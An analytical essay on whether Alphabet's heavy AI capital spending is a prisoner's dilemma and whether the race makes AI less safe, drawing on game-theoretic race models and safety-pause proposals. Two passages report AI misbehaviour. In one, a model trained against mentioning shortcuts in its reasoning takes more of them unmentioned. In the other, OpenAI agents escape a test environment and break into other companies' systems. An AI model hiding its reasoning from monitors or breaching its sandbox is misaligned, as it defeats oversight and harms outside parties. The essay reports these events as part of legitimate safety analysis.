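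The technology investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Larry Page had told people inside Google he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Page co-founded Google and holds shares with extra votes, but the remark is second-hand and is weak evidence of how Alphabet sets its budget.

A simple game shows what is at stake when Alphabet and one rival each choose whether to hold back or spend heavily. The numbers are illustrative and represent each company's long-run profit, with Alphabet's first.

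**Illustration 1: joint spending pays 6 each**

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **Alphabet spends** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

If the rival holds back, Alphabet earns 13 by spending and 10 by holding back. If the rival spends, Alphabet earns 6 by spending and 3 by holding back. Spending is better either way, and the same is true for the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both spend and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

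**Illustration 2: joint spending pays 12 each because the market grows**

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **Alphabet spends** | 13, 3 | 12, 12 |

Both companies still spend, for the same reason as before. But each now earns 12, more than the 10 it would have earned if both had held back, so neither regrets spending.

With the other payoffs fixed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when each company's payoff from joint spending is between 3 and 10. Above 10, there is no dilemma. Below 3, a company would do better to hold back if it knew its rival would spend, and the game would become a contest over who gives way first.

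The descriptions by Yoseloff and Cahn fit the first table. Porat told Shontell that the buildout was still at an early stage compared with the value Alphabet expects from AI, which fits the second. Zuckerberg's remarks could fit either one, since a company can waste some billions and still come out ahead. Companies would all spend under either table, so their spending does not settle the matter. Chief executives' statements that they can't risk stopping don't settle it either.

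The game leaves out a lot. Real companies choose how much to spend and can change the amount every quarter. They also do business with each other, as Alphabet does with Anthropic, so a rival's spending can raise Alphabet's profit. The payoffs cover only the companies, but customers could gain from cheap computing even if the shareholders who paid for it lost money.

### What would settle the argument

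Nobody can observe what the companies would have earned if they had all limited their spending, so the closest substitute is the return on the extra capital across the whole industry. The second table fits better if the hyperscalers' combined profits, after full depreciation, rise by more than investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. The first table fits better if Alphabet's gains come mainly at its rivals' expense, or if the companies spend heavily just to keep the profits they already had.

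The early figures for Cloud favour the supporters. Its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion a year earlier to about $11.1 billion, a margin of 36.2% on revenue of $30.7 billion. The $7.5 billion quarterly increase is equivalent to $30 billion a year. Alphabet spent about $160 billion on capex in the four quarters to September 2026, so even if all of it had gone to Cloud, the extra profit would be a return of about 19% before tax. Cloud doesn't seem to have grown simply by taking customers from Microsoft, since revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes.

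That 19% is a rough figure, and it probably makes the spending look better than it is. Most of the depreciation on the new servers is still to come, some of the profit came from selling hardware, some of the growth came from earlier capex, and prices are high while computing is scarce. But the calculation leaves out any benefit the servers bring to Search, YouTube or Google DeepMind.

A better test would follow the servers Alphabet bought in 2024 and 2025 through their six-year lives and compare what they earned with what they cost to buy and run. It would need the rental prices of older chips once supply catches up with demand, the share of Cloud revenue from customers who pay out of their own earnings, and an estimate of how much search profit Google would have lost without AI. The critics will have been wrong about the returns if margins hold after the shortage ends and ordinary businesses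 are paying most of the bills. If prices collapse and AI developers cancel their contracts, the supporters will have been wrong to expect the market to outlast the shortage.

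## Does the spending feed a race that makes AI less safe?

Many people who work on AI safety, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, worry that competition between AI companies makes accidents more likely. Hassabis said in February 2025 that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

The argument that capital spending makes AI less safe has four steps. When rivals spend more, a developer loses more by falling behind. Each developer therefore builds more computing capacity and releases models sooner. This rush leaves less time and fewer resources for safety. Finally, because a catastrophe would hurt everyone, no developer counts the full harm when deciding how fast to go.

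A race can be profitable and still unsafe. If Alphabet builds data centres that nobody needs, its shareholders lose money but nobody is in danger. If the market grows enough for every company to profit from heavy spending, people outside those companies may still bear a risk that doesn't appear in the companies' accounts. Google Cloud's high margins are therefore not evidence for or against safety.

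Most of the work on this argument is about the industry in general, so applying it to Alphabet's capital spending takes some inference. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) comes closer to Alphabet than most. It mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race, but the players in its model are countries. Hassabis applies the argument to his own company, though he talks about competition, not Alphabet's budget.

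### Does more computing mean faster development?

Google's leaders clearly fear falling behind. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he called the race between companies "pretty life or death for them". But in 2022 Google was frightened by a rival's product, so rivals' data centres matter to this argument only as far as they lead to better models.

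Hassabis has also suggested that scarcity slows the race. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory limit how quickly AI can grow, and that this might provide natural guardrails. If so, heavy capital spending weakens the guardrails, because large orders give suppliers a reason to build more factories. That effect takes years. In the short run the supply of chips is limited, so Alphabet's purchases leave fewer for other buyers.

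Not all of Alphabet's AI spending goes toward training frontier models. Just over half of its machine-learning compute goes to Cloud, where some servers do other work, such as answering a bank's queries. But Cloud's customers also include Anthropic, so some of that capacity still goes into frontier research, though outsiders can't tell how much.

More computing power hasn't always brought Google's releases forward. The next Gemini, for example, was delayed in mid-2026. The spending probably speeds up the whole industry, but by less than one would expect from the totals.

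### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race could reduce safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

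A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it scores 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

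| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in these cases, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from a risky win. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

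The race is also more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' positions than when they know neither. A leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. But the last row shows that sharing all this information can be safer than each team knowing only its own position.

Capital spending would raise a team's capability in this model, but the model doesn't let teams buy capability, and Abraham and colleagues point out that it leaves out the incentives behind investment. The effect of spending therefore has to be inferred, and it could make the race safer or more dangerous. If computing power decides who wins, cutting corners gains little and the race is safer. If rivals match each other's spending, the leaders end up close together, which is when the winner takes the most risk.

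Alphabet's position in the industry also has mixed effects. It rents chips to other developers, which helps more teams stay in the race. But it also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains something if Anthropic wins, which lowers its e.

### When more money makes AI safer

Compute also supports safety research, so a richer developer might be safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this depends on how many firms are racing. In their model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

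As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Up to a critical number of firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Beyond that number, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

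The resources each firm has are the closest thing to capex in any of these models. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms in the race, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put resources into both speed and safety. With many firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. Alphabet's spending could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending partly on how many developers can keep up. Nobody has measured whether the number of firms in the industry is above or below the critical number.

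### How much speed comes from competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Gan tried to quantify the race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Arriving earlier gives a lab a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

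Slowing down gives safety research more time, so in the baseline a month's delay reduces the danger. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If a common rule binds all the labs, they gain from waiting as long as

V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the money later. A lab racing on its own waits only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds. The last term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals.

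Gan's baseline assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it cut the hazard by 0.25%. Racing labs would want a cut of about 8.3%, 33 times as much.

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
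| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and uses the model to work out what would have to drive it. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the baseline. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%, though these are not specifically for a takeoff at full speed.

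The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the takeoff. That is a serious omission for Alphabet, which has a large and profitable cloud business. A lab with that much to gain from serving customers might put less of its compute into research.

Capital spending would correspond to the model's total compute, which doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so the model can't show that Alphabet's spending speeds up the race. The risk depends on how labs use their machines, and a lab with huge data centres could still go slowly by using most of the capacity to serve customers.

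Gan also tests what happens when labs do more safety work. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster, and it is 4% with the same safety share under a common rule. But safety research in this model doesn't improve as total compute grows, so the model leaves out one way a bigger data centre could help.

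### Would fear of catastrophe hold developers back?

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer gains by racing when its rivals hold back. It may not gain if it would itself suffer in a catastrophe. Suppose that, to a developer, winning is worth 10, losing is worth -10, a catastrophe is worth -90, and joint restraint is worth 0. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one developer races or two.

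At a 5% chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so each developer is tempted to race and the dilemma holds. At a 20% chance, racing alone is worth −10, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the rival races, the developer should also race, because racing is worth −18 and holding back is worth −26. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both developers can keep holding back without punishment, as long as each believes the other will.

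*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the dilemma on related grounds. It argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest, because racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race, and because people may overestimate the benefits of winning.

Which game Alphabet is playing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for Alphabet compared with losing the race. A person can think human extinction is far worse than coming second, but a company can lose no more than everything it owns, which is what the labs in Gan's model lose in a catastrophe. They still race, because each adds only part of the danger and a rival could cause the catastrophe anyway. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that the race will stop only if developers bear the losses from a catastrophe themselves, and proposes legal liability as one way to make them do so. But liability can't take more from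 a company than it has, so it would work better for large accidents than for human extinction.

### Google's own record

Some of Google's conduct fits the claim that rushing leaves less room for safety work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card lacked detail. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. The late model card shows that Google put the release ahead of the paperwork, but not that it skipped the tests. The episode also came before most of the increase in capital spending.

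Google has since published more, including an account of its own mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other developers can learn from this result, and a company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to publish it.

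In September 2026 Google also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

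This record is too mixed to show that the race has made Google less careful over time. The relevant comparison is with what Google would have done under less pressure, which is unknown. Hassabis has said he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He said at Stanford that it might have arrived ten years later that way, with specialised systems bringing benefits in the meantime.

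### Can one developer slow down alone?

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that AI developers were in a "prisoners' dilemma". Making a model safer takes time, so "a defector has some advantage". He wanted governments to get involved, with rules that could change as fast as the technology.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis argues that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and proposes an American standards body funded mostly by the industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis wanted it working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global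 AI watchdog* (2026).

Later that month Alphabet raised its capex guidance by $15 billion. Asking for a slowdown while paying for more computing may not be hypocritical. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a firm can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still race until there is one, because it would lose the lead by slowing down alone, and much of the danger would remain.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Google, made a similar case in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which reported on the petition in July, says OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. American developers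 and officials also fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Some commentators were more suspicious, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks whether the companies want a safety pause or a "strategic retreat".

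Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei, arguing that each company can slow down when it needs to without waiting for an industry-wide agreement (בליזובסקי, 2026, *האם צריך להאט את מרוץ הבינה המלאכותית?*). Some evidence supports this. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into other companies' systems, and it is still one of the leading developers. But a short pause after an accident sets a company back much less than going slowly for years.

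Gan's model gives some support to both sides. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs too, from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, and that reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. So restraint by Google alone would help, but Google would bear the full burden and get a small part of the benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to respond to a firm that slows down, provided its commitment is credible.

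A binding agreement would be hard to reach. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks reaching one could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

### What Alphabet's contracts would do to a slowdown

If governments imposed a slowdown, Alphabet would still have to honour its long-term purchase commitments. It would therefore have more reason to resist the slowdown, or to ask for a weaker one, than a company that rented its computing by the month. This is an inference from the contracts.

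How much a slowdown would cost Alphabet depends on what it restricted and how long it lasted. A limit on frontier research would free machines for customers, who were still short of capacity in late 2026, so Alphabet could keep earning money by renting them out. A limit that also stopped Anthropic and other AI developers from training would cost more, because Alphabet would lose both the use of its own research machines and business from some of its largest customers. Gan's common rule extends the takeoff by 51 months, which is most of the six years over which Alphabet writes off a server.

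Data centres that keep growing during a slowdown also create a problem when it ends. Gan points out that a lab that pauses reaches each later stage with more compute than it would otherwise have had. It has also had longer to work on safety, but if the rule collapsed, every developer could resume at a faster pace than before.

The contracts may also make rivals less willing to hold back. In a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same, and a company that has ordered years of additional computing is harder to trust. Alphabet could say the machines are for customers, but its rivals couldn't check that unless it let someone inspect how it used them.
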